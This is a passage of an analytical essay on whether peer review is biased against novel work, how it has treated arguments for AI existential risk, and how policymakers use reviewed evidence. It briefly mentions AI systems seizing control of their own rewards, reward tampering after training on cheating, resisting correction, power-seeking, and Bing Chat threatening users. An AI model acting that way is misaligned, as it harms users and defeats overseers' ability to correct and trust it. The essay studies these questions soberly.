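Boudreau and colleagues ran the best-controlled test, in a real grant competition at a large American medical school. They recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate 150 proposals for research on an endocrine-related disease and assigned proposals to evaluators at random, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities. The researchers measured novelty by the extent to which each proposal combined subject keywords that had never appeared together in a published record, based on a search of more than 22 million records.

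A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average, or about seven places out of 150. That drop could easily lose a proposal near the cut-off its funding, though it would make no difference to one ranked hundredth. Doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the penalty. Further tests suggested that evaluators had trouble judging unfamiliar work, which fits the picture of honest conservatism rather well, and gave less support to the idea that they were protecting their own interests.

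Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk, which they distinguish from novelty, in 103,164 rounds of R01 grant funding that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2015. Most American biomedical laboratories depend on these grants, and scientists can apply to renew them when they run out. Azoulay and Greenblatt compared the renewal rates of the riskiest and the safest tenth of grants, using four measures of risk.

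| Measure of risk | Difference in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|
| Results were either breakthroughs or failures | −9.5 | 20.5% |
| Results disrupted earlier work | −11.1 | 24.4% |
| The scientist moved away from their own earlier work | −6.9 | 15.2% |
| The work stood apart from what others in the field were doing | −4.0 | 9.5% |

All four measures rely on what the first round of funding produced, which a renewal panel can also see, so part of the penalty may be for failing rather than for taking risks. Azoulay and Greenblatt also accept that some penalty may be right, since funders have to answer for failed projects. They suspect the penalty is too large, because it was steeper in novel areas of research and because patents cited the riskier grants more often when panels did renew them. Their sample contains only projects that had already won funding,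 so the penalty for first-time applicants may be larger.

In the same data, however, novelty was associated with higher renewal rates, which complicates the claim that panels dislike new ideas. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, an evidence review, calls peer review "probably anti-innovation", but this result makes that conclusion seem slightly too simple.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's *Bias against Novelty in Science* found that novel published papers tended to appear in journals with lower average citations than expected. Recognition came late, and more from other fields than from the papers' own. Editors at more-cited journals may have rejected these papers, or their authors may have submitted them to less-cited journals from the start. A sample of published papers cannot distinguish these explanations because it includes no rejections.

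### Forty-nine journals that favoured novel papers

*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) analyses peer review files from two publishers, including files for rejected manuscripts. It covers 20,538 manuscripts from the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 from 47 journals in the physical sciences.

They measured novelty by which journals each manuscript cited together. A pair of journals is unusual if other papers rarely cite both. A manuscript's novelty score depends on its most unusual pairs, and its conventionality score depends on its typical pair. A manuscript can therefore score high on both if it cites mostly common pairs and a few unusual ones.

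The journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. A mostly familiar paper with something unexpected in it therefore had the best chance of acceptance. *Cell* was an exception, since its editors tended to reject the most conventional work.

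The preference for novelty came mostly from editors. Referees' recommendations hardly varied with a paper's novelty, except at the physical science journals, where they slightly favoured novel papers. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reports, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points. Referees disagreed no more about novel papers than about others, which counts against the worry about split reports.

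The study by Teplitskiy and colleagues is good evidence against the claim that refereeing always favours the familiar, but it has two weaknesses that matter here. The researchers usually needed a manuscript's published version to calculate its scores. They could not find one for 46.1% of the submissions that *Cell* rejected, and they had to leave out most of the physical science submissions. A paper so unorthodox that no journal ever took it would be missing from the data. In a check of 2,778 *Cell* submissions for which they had both the original and the published text, novelty at submission also predicted acceptance. That check addresses changes made during revision, but not the absence of papers that were never published.

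The other weakness is that a paper can combine references in an unusual way without dissenting. A biologist who applies the mathematics of networks to cells will score high and may contradict nobody, while someone who argues that the field's main method is unsound can cite the same journals as everyone else. The keyword measure that Boudreau and colleagues used has the same limitation, so neither study tested how referees treat a paper that contradicts their views.

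Manuscripts that cited more journals relative to the length of their reference lists did worse, by 4.6 points for each standard deviation. This smaller finding is unfavorable to the case for AI existential risk, because an argument that draws on machine learning, decision theory, computer security and politics will cite a wide range of journals.

### Why finished work may fare better than proposals

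Teplitskiy and colleagues explain the conflict between their result and the grant studies using a model from Gross and Bergstrom's *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*. In the model, reviewers are unbiased and like to have their beliefs changed. A surprising idea is by definition one they currently think unlikely. They mark it down in a proposal because the applicant has nothing to change their minds with. If the idea comes as a finished study, the results can change their minds, and the surprise then counts in its favour.

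If that is right, much of the case for AI risk resembles a grant proposal even when it appears in a finished paper. A paper forecasting that AI systems will be able to defeat human defences has no result that could overcome a referee's doubts. But a doubtful referee can follow each step of the argument that most long-term goals give a system reason to seek power, and may change their mind. So the grant studies are probably a better guide than the study of 49 journals to how referees will treat the forecasts in premises 1 and 4, although none of these studies covered reviews of forecasts about AI.

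Referees' judgments of novelty can also depend on a field's habits. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that papers with a larger share of recent references scored higher on empirical novelty, and papers with a larger share of old references scored lower. This is only a correlation, and people working on new topics naturally cite new papers. Still, a paper that builds on decades-old decision theory may seem out of date to a referee who mostly reads recent preprints.

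### The proposal to abolish review before publication

Heesen and Bright think the remedy is to stop refereeing papers before publication. Authors would put a paper on a public archive when they thought it was ready, and revise it as criticisms came in. Journals would become curated collections of papers that were already public, and would use referees to choose them.

Heesen and Bright assess ending peer review before publication by how much knowledge science would produce and how quickly. They consider the likely effects one by one and conclude that, on present evidence, each is either an improvement or no clear loss. Results would appear months earlier, and researchers would decide for themselves what was worth reading and criticising. Libraries would save money. They cite estimates of about £4,000 to publish and distribute a journal article, and $10 to keep one on arXiv. A scientist's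 reputation would depend less on an editor and up to three referees, and more on whether the wider community used the work.

Heesen and Bright are "not convinced" that review before publication holds back unorthodox ideas, and they do not claim that such ideas would flourish without it. Scientists build careers on recognition from their colleagues, so they have reason to choose topics that their colleagues already care about, with or without referees. If Heesen and Bright are right, abolishing review before publication would not have made AI academics more receptive to the case for existential risk. It would only have let defenders of that case publish freely, which they were already doing on blogs and preprint servers.

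Heesen and Bright are less confident about the effect of fame. A good journal can bring an unknown author to the field's attention, and without that help people might read only authors they had already heard of. They reply that referees often favour prestigious authors too, and that nobody knows whether fame matters more with peer review or without it.

The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom answered Heesen and Bright in the same journal with *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022). He objects that they ignore the cost of changing the system, overlook ways in which review before publication helps to avoid bias, and forget the drawbacks of the extra papers that would appear.

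Changing over would be a one-time burden, while any benefits would last, so the burden alone seems a weak reason to keep the present system. But it still undermines Heesen and Bright's argument that we need not weigh the different effects against each other because none clearly favours the status quo. Even one real drawback to changing over means that we do have to weigh them, which Heesen and Bright have not tried to do. The objection about bias is strongest where referees do not know the author's name, since readers of a public archive nearly always would.

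Heesen and Bright partly answer the worry about extra papers by arguing that almost anything gets into some journal eventually. That is less reassuring now that language models can write a plausible paper in minutes.

### The standing of AI risk among academics

The evidence that machine learning academics looked down on arguments for AI existential risk is mostly testimony. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research and the wider community worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares the feeling to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's main funder also funds a good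 deal of AI safety research, but the article criticizes that community rather than simply arguing its case.

Suspecting that someone is a recruiter is different from disagreeing with their argument. A suspicious referee may stop reading at the word "extinction", and hiding the author's name would not help, because the subject gives the author away. Krueger has also given a reason for the suspicion that is fairer to academics. He wrote on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers post, that unsupported claims there had led some established researchers to place its members at "the peak of 'mount stupid'", where confidence is high and knowledge low. One such claim was that AIs will be "rational agents".

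Attitudes have changed since. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in alignment research with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But a department can welcome students who want to make models safer and still think it absurd that AI might kill everyone. The popularity of safety research therefore shows that the subject has become respectable, but it is weaker evidence of how a referee would receive the full four-premise argument.

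### Why safety researchers do not submit

In 2023 Krueger described the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in machine learning venues. They said the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it. In his account, none of them complained that referees had rejected their work.

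Other researchers told Transformer that review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said the wait is about three months at the fastest conferences, which he thinks is as damaging in frontier AI as a three-year delay would be elsewhere. The wait is a weaker reason to avoid review than it seems, because NeurIPS accepts papers that are already online, so an author can post a preprint today and submit the same text to referees. Preprints still take time to write, however, and Jacob Hilton, who heads the Alignment Research Center, says that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for writing.

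These reasons make it hard to blame referees for a shortage of papers. If a hundred people could defend the risk case in a paper and ninety never submit one, the literature will be thin however open-minded the referees are. A defender might answer that the field's low standing caused some of this reluctance, because people do not learn to write for an audience that regards them as cranks. That is plausible for the years that Krueger and Saphra describe, though it should matter less each year. Not submitting also spares authors competition and criticism from strangers, though nobody would list that as a reason.

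Researchers who avoid peer review can also miss earlier work. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with academic venues and so "reinvent" existing methods. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. A referee from natural language processing would have recognised a reinvented method and rejected the paper because the method wasn't new, not out of prejudice or by chance.

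Some arguments for AI existential risk have passed peer review, and anyone who claims that referees block them has to explain why. For example, the paper by Michael Cohen and colleagues on agents that seize control of their own rewards passed review at *AI Magazine*, which belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main learned societies. It is therefore false that no AI venue will print such an argument.

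The publication of one paper defending the risk case in a society's magazine does not refute the claim that such papers have a harder time in peer review. Suppose referees accept 25% of ordinary papers but only 5% of equally good ones that defend the risk case. If twenty papers defending it are submitted, there is still a 64% chance that at least one is accepted. A society's magazine also differs from a top conference, where machine learning researchers build their careers. ICLR's acceptance of a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues partly answers that objection, but we can't tell from two acceptances how often referees reject such papers without also knowing the number of rejections.

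### arXiv's rule on position papers

For authors who avoided referees, arXiv was the obvious place to publish something more formal than a blog post. In October 2025 its computer science section largely closed this route for review articles and position papers. These must now be "accepted at a journal or a conference and complete successful peer ...", according to the rule as quoted by the Stanford Digital Repository. The technology news site 404 Media reports that authors must send proof of review with their submission and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

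arXiv gave a flood of submissions as its reason. Language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results, and the computer science section was getting hundreds of review articles a month. arXiv described many of these as little more than annotated bibliographies. It also said that the change was mainly one of enforcement. Its rules had never promised to take such papers, and moderators had let some in when they were of academic interest and came from a known researcher.

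The explanation is believable, because a detector flagged many submissions to NeurIPS's 2026 position paper track as AI-written. The rule does not mention existential risk, and it applies equally to sceptics who want to post a rebuttal. But a rule with a sensible purpose can still fall hardest on people whose views the field does not share, because they will find it hardest to get the required acceptance.

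arXiv's rule most affects authors for whom a preprint would have been the only scholarly outlet. Someone with no university post who has written a careful defence of premise 3 must now persuade referees before the paper can appear on arXiv, where machine learning researchers usually look. NeurIPS, for example, rejects most position papers. Stanford authors can use the university's own repository, which gives each paper a permanent identifier for citations, but independent authors cannot. They can still post on philosophy archives, personal websites and forums, but their work loses the appearance of a research paper that an arXiv listing used to give it. Critics such as Bender and Alkhatib already thought that appearance was misleading.

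The effect also depends on what arXiv's moderators call a position paper. Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorem about power-seeking would presumably still count as research, while the same idea in prose might not. An author can respond by adding a small experiment or a formal model, whether or not the argument needs it. Machine learning referees already push authors towards measurable results in the same way.

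Hahn (2026), in *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, describes a related refusal. arXiv rejected her submission because it "does not contain sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". She objects that peer scrutiny is supposed to decide this, and that preprints exist so that it can happen openly and quickly. She has a point about the wording, since a moderator who judges whether a paper is substantive is doing a referee's job without writing a referee's report. But someone has to turn away annotated bibliographies. Heesen and Bright's plan needs an archive that takes whatever authors think is ready, and arXiv, the largest in computer science, has decided that it can't do that for papers without new results.

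### Telling gatekeeping from deserved rejection

A rejection alone doesn't show whether the field was prejudiced or the paper was bad. It is also no sign of merit, though people who tell stories about misunderstood genius tend to forget this. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the basic forces of nature, which *Nature* rejected as "too removed from reality". People don't collect stories about the papers that *Nature* rightly rejected for the same reason.

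Referees' reports can help show whether a paper was rejected for its faults or for its unorthodox conclusion. If a referee quotes a sentence and shows that "goal" has changed its meaning since page two, the author can check the criticism, and it is evidence that the rejection was deserved. Calling the subject science fiction without engaging with any of the premises is evidence of gatekeeping. A request for experiments could be either. It is fair for the claim about training, but if the paper defends only the reasoning about power, the referee is probably applying the wrong standard. Even specific criticism can reflect bias, because a referee who dislikes a conclusion will look harder for faults, and may object to real ones that they would have forgiven in a paper they agreed with.

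An experiment could test whether referees treat pessimistic papers about AI more harshly than equally speculative optimistic ones. An experimenter could write two versions of a manuscript with the same structure and quality of evidence, one concluding that advanced systems will probably resist correction and the other that they will probably accept it, and send each to different referees. If referees called only the pessimistic version unscientific, that would be strong evidence of gatekeeping. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 25% and 15%, at the usual 5% threshold, the experiment would need about 250 decisions on each version. Comparing referees' scores instead would require fewer reviews, but referees would still have to do a lot of unpaid reading.

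The only direct testimony about such a double standard comes from inside OpenAI. A former researcher there told Transformer that the company had a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee, speaking anonymously, described policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for unflattering implications, and colleagues avoiding projects that they expected the company to block. These reviewers were clearing documents for release by a company with products to sell. Academic referees may have no such bias, or may have the opposite one. But if the accounts are accurate, pessimistic work was being lost before it could be submitted to a journal.

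Most people are convinced by cases where rejected work was later vindicated, but the general record does not favour rejected authors. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* tracked manuscripts that one journal had rejected and another had published. They received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally took them. They would probably have done better if editors regularly turned away work that was ahead of its time. The average could still hide a few cases like Fermi's, and citations are a poor measure of truth, especially for novel papers, which researchers tend to notice late.

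An existential catastrophe would be the most important confirmation of the arguments for AI risk, but it would come too late to be useful. Smaller predictions can be checked sooner, for instance that models trained on mild cheating will go on to tamper with their own rewards. Even a correct prediction does not prove that a referee was wrong to reject the paper, because referees judge the argument, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

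None of the studies described here measured how referees treat papers about AI risk. Krueger and Saphra report what academics thought, not what they decided as referees. Bareis and colleagues read 81 papers, all of them published, so their sample can't show what happened to unpublished ones. The studies also don't count how many papers defending the risk case authors have sent to machine learning venues, how many were rejected, or how that compares with other conceptual papers. ICLR's public reviews would be a reasonable place to start, though they would not cover papers that authors decided weren't worth submitting.

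## What peer review gives policymakers

Most officials who have to decide what to do about AI cannot check the arguments themselves. In the time they have, they cannot tell whether an experiment on reward hacking measured what it was supposed to, and they may not notice that two papers use "goal" in different senses. They can ask an adviser, but choosing one is hard because distinguished scientists disagree about whether to take the warnings about AI seriously. So they look for a sign that independent experts have examined an argument and found it good enough. Publication in a journal is the sign most familiar to governments, and Hanna and Bender rely on it when they urge regulators to listen to scholars who practise peer review.

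### What makes a mark of approval worth having

A mark of approval is informative only if unsound work is less likely to get it than sound work. The reviewers must therefore be able to reject work and must gain nothing by approving it. A company's own staff may well be right to approve its safety report, but they would probably have approved a bad one too. The procedure must also be known in advance. Otherwise an organisation that dislikes one panel's verdict can convene another panel and report only the favourable verdict.

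Journals and conferences meet these conditions fairly well. They publish their rules, reject many papers and use referees whom the author did not choose. But a rejected author can submit elsewhere without telling anyone, so "peer-reviewed" means only that some venue eventually accepted the paper. In the earlier example, with referees as alert as those at the *BMJ*, a conference accepted 30% of sound papers and about 11% of flawed ones. If every author tries up to five such conferences without changing the paper, about 83% of the sound papers and over 40% of the flawed ones get in somewhere. If a paper has an even chance of being sound before review, acceptance by one particular conference at the first attempt raises that chance to 74%, but acceptance by any of the five raises it only to about two thirds. It therefore helps to know which venue accepted a paper and after how many attempts,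 though authors seldom disclose the number of attempts.

An official also has to defend her decision to people who dislike it, so she needs legitimacy as well as accuracy. According to Transformer, slow scientific procedures such as peer review and years of training earn scientists a great deal of public trust, and AI safety researchers gave up some of that trust when they built their own institutions outside universities. A minister who acts on a correct argument from a web forum may still lose the vote. The legitimacy that peer review provides does not depend on how many errors referees catch, so the public may trust the procedure more than its record deserves.

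### Investigating a claim and accepting it

Michael Cohen, whose paper on agents that seize control of their own rewards appeared in *AI Magazine*, thinks officials should rely on peer-reviewed work. He takes the danger seriously, and has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. But he distinguishes between finding a claim worth investigating and accepting it. He thinks researchers should take up unreviewed claims that would matter a great deal if true and try to turn them into papers that ordinary referees can judge, and that funders should pay for this work. Officials, and anyone who reports what a field has established, should wait for the result. If a claim still cannot get past referees after serious attempts, he thinks people should be very reluctant to base their worldview on it.

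Cohen accepts academic books as well as papers, and he would also accept open agreement among everyone competent to judge, which is how physicists came to accept general relativity. He does not accept forum comments as a substitute for peer review. Commenters cannot stop publication, so an author has less reason to take them seriously. When an argument in the comments runs to six levels of replies, nobody reads it and the post stays up.

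Cohen admits that following the rule can lead to mistakes. If a president had come across LessWrong before Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and refused to base policy on such immature work, Cohen thinks that would have been a mistake, but one that came from following a principle that usually works. Researchers could still have continued their work. He also gives an example of what he thinks happens without the rule. Many safety researchers believe that a sufficiently advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably kill everyone. Cohen knew of no refereed defence of this claim and believes it is false. In his account, such a claim starts as a post that makes it seem worth looking into. Others repeat this, the claim comes to seem plausible, and people start work that assumes it is true.

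Cohen trusts peer review mainly because it is popular. Many communities have wanted a good way to establish the truth together, Cohen argues, and nearly every academic discipline and many governments have settled on peer review, so a small group of clever people should not expect to do better. This popularity is weaker evidence of accuracy than Cohen supposes. It would be powerful evidence if each discipline had tried several methods and kept the best, but according to Baldwin's history, much of peer review's spread was due to editors' workloads and American politics.

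Cohen's rule also leaves the official with refereed papers that contradict each other. She will find both Leonard Dung's argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and David Thorstad's argument against runaway self-improvement. The rule reduces her reading to a manageable amount and removes many bad arguments, but someone still has to weigh those that remain.

### What waiting costs

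NeurIPS takes twenty weeks to decide on a paper. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows by a factor of 2.4 in that time, and by a factor of ten during a year of journal review. An official who used only peer-reviewed measurements of AI capabilities would be regulating systems that developers had already replaced.

Even assessments that don't wait for a journal go out of date quickly. Writing on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence for governments, ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note saying that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently".

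The slowness of peer review is a much weaker excuse for leaving the conceptual parts of the risk case unreviewed. The reasoning behind premise 3, that systems with long-term goals would have reason to gain power, has hardly changed since Bostrom's book came out twelve years ago, which is enough time for any journal to review it. Cohen's rule seems about right for that premise but too strict for measurements of capability. An official could reasonably accept a recent measurement from a group with a good record and still require that someone outside the author's circle check the inference from capability to catastrophe.

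### What American agencies must do

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, dealt with many of these problems in a December 2004 bulletin. The Federal Register (2005), the government's official journal, printed it with a long explanation. Under the bulletin, agencies must have qualified specialists review important scientific information before releasing it as their official view. OMB calls this peer review, but the agency usually picks the reviewers of its own report. This makes it closer to commissioned review, in which an author's organisation chooses the experts and often pays them.

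OMB held that earlier publication in a journal is "not by itself sufficient grounds" for skipping further review. Journals vary widely in how rigorously they review papers, and a journal's referees may never have considered something the government needs to know, such as how uncertain a finding is. Critics who treat a journal's acceptance as the standard for policy are therefore asking for less than OMB does.

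The requirements are stricter for a scientific assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. The agency must publish the reviewers' names, their instructions, their report and its reply. It cannot use its own scientists as reviewers, and it has to give reviewers access to the key data and models, which journal referees often do not get. A federal assessment of whether people might lose control of AI would surely qualify as controversial, so the stricter requirements would apply whatever its estimated financial impact.

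OMB also separated the reviewers' job from the government's. Reviewers may judge whether the conclusions follow and whether the authors have been honest about uncertainty, but they are not to advise on "the amount of uncertainty that is acceptable" or on how much precaution to take. So even after a perfect review of the four-premise argument, officials would still have to decide whether to restrict AI.

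The rules are flexible about speed. OMB counts delay to government action as a drawback of review and exempts urgent information about health and safety. That exemption may be narrower than it sounds, because OMB's example is an announcement based on a recent clinical trial that experts had adequately reviewed before it began. Few arguments about future AI are based on a plan that experts reviewed in advance.

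OMB also expected review to help agencies politically, because it can "reduce the temptation for courts and legislators to second-guess" them. But whoever writes the rules of review can also use them to obstruct. In *OMB’s Second Draft of Peer Review Bulletin Creates New Problems* (2004), the American consumer group Public Citizen accused OMB of trying to force pro-industry domination of review panels in its first draft and of opening new routes for industry influence in its second. Public Citizen was campaigning for stronger regulation, so it had reason to put the matter harshly. Still, each additional review a government requires before it can warn the public gives companies another chance to delay the warning.

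### Grey literature and the Himalayan glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, needs to use grey literature. This means reports that companies, governments, institutes and campaign groups publish outside journals and academic presses. IPCC authors must give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists. They may use other reports, but they then have an extra responsibility to check the quality of each source. Under these rules, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs and social media are not acceptable.

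The IPCC tightened the rules after an embarrassing mistake. In 2007 its chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner if the earth kept warming at its current rate. Glaciers that large cannot melt so fast. No refereed study supported the date, which came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had taken it from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which relied on the remarks of one glaciologist.

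Experts and governments reviewed the IPCC's drafts, and some of them questioned this passage, but the authors left the date in. The passage also contained a contradictory prediction that 100,000 square kilometres of the ice would remain in 2035. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Later that year the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, recommended clearer guidance on unreviewed sources and a stronger role for the editors who make sure that authors respond to comments.

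A ban on grey literature would have prevented the mistake, but so would following two citations back to a magazine. The ban would also have removed a lot of useful evidence from a volume of nearly a thousand pages to prevent an error in one paragraph. A similar mistake could happen in AI policy if a government paper cites an institute's report for a probability of extinction that the institute took from a blog post. Each citation would make the number look more official even though nobody had tested it.

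### The International AI Safety Report

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked for an equivalent assessment of AI. It has never relied only on peer-reviewed work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that the field was moving too fast for every source to have been peer-reviewed, and promises to cite only high-quality sources.

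For the first full edition, in 2025, they listed six signs of quality. A good source makes an original contribution, deals thoroughly and accurately with earlier research, discusses objections in good faith, describes and defends its methods, admits their limitations and has influenced other scientists. A referee would look for most of these, and an official's adviser could check them by reading the paper. Influence is the exception. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" has been very influential, but Hanna and Bender call it junk science.

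Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, warn readers about commercial interests by putting an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated" references, meaning papers published by an AI company or whose authors are mostly company employees. Of the first 40 references, 31 have an asterisk, largely because companies are the main source of information about their own models. The mark seems to depend on peer review as well. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has no asterisk, though most of its authors worked for Google. It appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed conference. If that is why it has no asterisk, Bengio and colleagues are treating peer review as partly making up for a conflict of interest.

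The International AI Safety Report describes how it was reviewed. Outside specialists read early drafts. A complete draft then went to a panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to representatives of industry and civil society. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. The writers considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

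This process only partly meets OMB's standards. Far more people reviewed the draft than would review a journal article, and the report names them. But OMB's most basic test of independence is that a reviewer had no part in producing the draft, and the recommended citation lists the senior advisers, who reviewed it, as authors. Under the published procedure, no reviewer can block publication.

The breadth of the group is probably more useful to an official than its formal independence. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued in a book that estimating the probability of catastrophe from AI more capable than people is not meaningful. If they and Geoffrey Hinton can all accept a text, an official can be fairly confident that it does not represent one camp. But such a group will tend to agree on cautious sentences. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues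 wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk but were improving in relevant areas. They added that the evidence on risks from future AI comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. These statements are useful to an official who had thought the danger either proven or absurd, but they do not settle any of the four premises.

### Claims that companies make about their own models

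Governments depend on companies for much of what they know about the most advanced models, and Transformer describes the companies as "checking their own homework". As a remedy, the editors of *Nature* proposed in September 2025 that companies send their models to journals. *Nature* had just published a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through a journal's peer review.

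Eight referees reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published their reports with it. They pointed out that DeepSeek had said too little about safety, for instance about how easily someone could build an unsafe model on top of R1. DeepSeek added a section on its safety tests and compared the results with those of rival models. It also gave more detail about its training data and cut some descriptions that made the model sound human. These changes improved the paper, and because the reports are public, an official can see what the referees asked for and whether they got it.

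Review could not affect the release, because DeepSeek had made R1 available for anyone to download in January 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. R1 was also a favourable case for review because outsiders could test the model themselves, which is much harder when a company keeps its model on its own servers. A company that can choose which models to submit may also pick the ones that make it look good. Journal review of company claims is still better than none, provided that officials do not treat a paper in *Nature* as certification that a model is safe.

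### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and sixteen colleagues argued that policies that commit governments heavily should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address.

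Bommasani and a larger group developed the argument in 2025, calling for policy that reflects scientific understanding instead of hype. They point out that what counts as evidence depends on the field. Health officials usually mean trials or observational data, while economic officials also accept theory and forecasts. This concession is important for the case that AI poses an existential risk, which would fail the standards of medicine but might meet those of economics. The group treats peer review as one indicator of credibility among others. It also recommends that governments seek out evidence by encouraging tests before a model's release, requiring companies to disclose more, monitoring harm and protecting independent researchers from legal threats.

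Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to the 2024 version in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but they think the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for evidence before acting will neglect certain dangers. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted. They add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had ties to industry that the article did not disclose.

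The last point is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not refute the article. The comparison with tobacco also has a weakness. Companies that wanted delay asked for more evidence, but honest scientists do too, so the request alone doesn't show whether the person making it wants delay.

Casper and colleagues also use the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, to show how a good record can mislead. They are right about the record, but evidence of the danger was available. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned of a disaster six months earlier, and they argued for hours against the launch the evening before. Managers overruled them. The lesson for AI policy is about which evidence to trust, since nine past successes were a poor guide to a launch in freezing weather.

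The most useful part of *Pitfalls* is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because making companies register their models, assess risks and report incidents produces the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures.

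The two sides now agree on most of what a government should do next, including testing, disclosure and the reporting of incidents. Bommasani and Casper were colleagues in the writing group for Bengio's 2026 report. The sides still disagree about how much evidence should come before a burdensome restriction, and whether process rules are as light a burden as Casper and colleagues suggest. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. That may be true of a register of large models, but it is less obviously true of all fifteen measures together.

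### How the standard of proof depends on the measure

A simple calculation shows why no single standard of evidence can suit every policy. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. A precaution is worth taking if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs, so:

lowest probability that justifies a precaution = cost ÷ (harm × share of the harm it prevents)

If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, a precaution that costs 1 unit and would prevent it completely is worth taking whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. An equally effective precaution that costs 200 units is worth taking only when the chance is above 20%. An official who thinks the chance is 5% should accept the cheap precaution and reject the expensive one, and can tell the public without contradiction that the evidence is good enough to justify the first but not the second.

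The share of harm a measure prevents matters as much as its cost. A duty to report incidents will not stop a catastrophe by itself. If it costs 1 unit and prevents 2% of the expected harm, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 5%. People who defend cheap measures often leave out the share prevented. The calculation also weighs all harm against money, which many people would refuse to do for human extinction.

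The same method shows when a referee's verdict should change a policy. Suppose an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if a certain paper is sound and 0.5% if it is not. She gives the paper an even chance of being sound, so her overall estimate is 5.25%. If a conference with alert referees accepts the paper, its chance of being sound rises to 74% and her estimate rises to about 7.5%. If the conference rejects it, her estimate falls to about 4.7%. All of these estimates are far above the 0.1% threshold for one precaution and far below the 20% threshold for the other, so the verdict should not change her decision on either. It would matter for a fully effective precaution that cost 60 units, which she should take only if her estimate is above 6%.

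Requiring peer review before any action applies one test to decisions that need very different amounts of confidence. Waiting for review makes sense when the referees' verdict could change the decision and little is likely to go wrong in the meantime. If a measure is very cheap and effective, officials can act before review begins.

### Price's argument about grave risks

The philosopher Huw Price takes this reasoning further in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. People who want to set a grave risk aside therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want others to take it seriously. Institutions already accept such asymmetries. Emergency rooms treat many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks to avoid missing one who is, and criminal courts let some guilty people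 go to avoid convicting the innocent.

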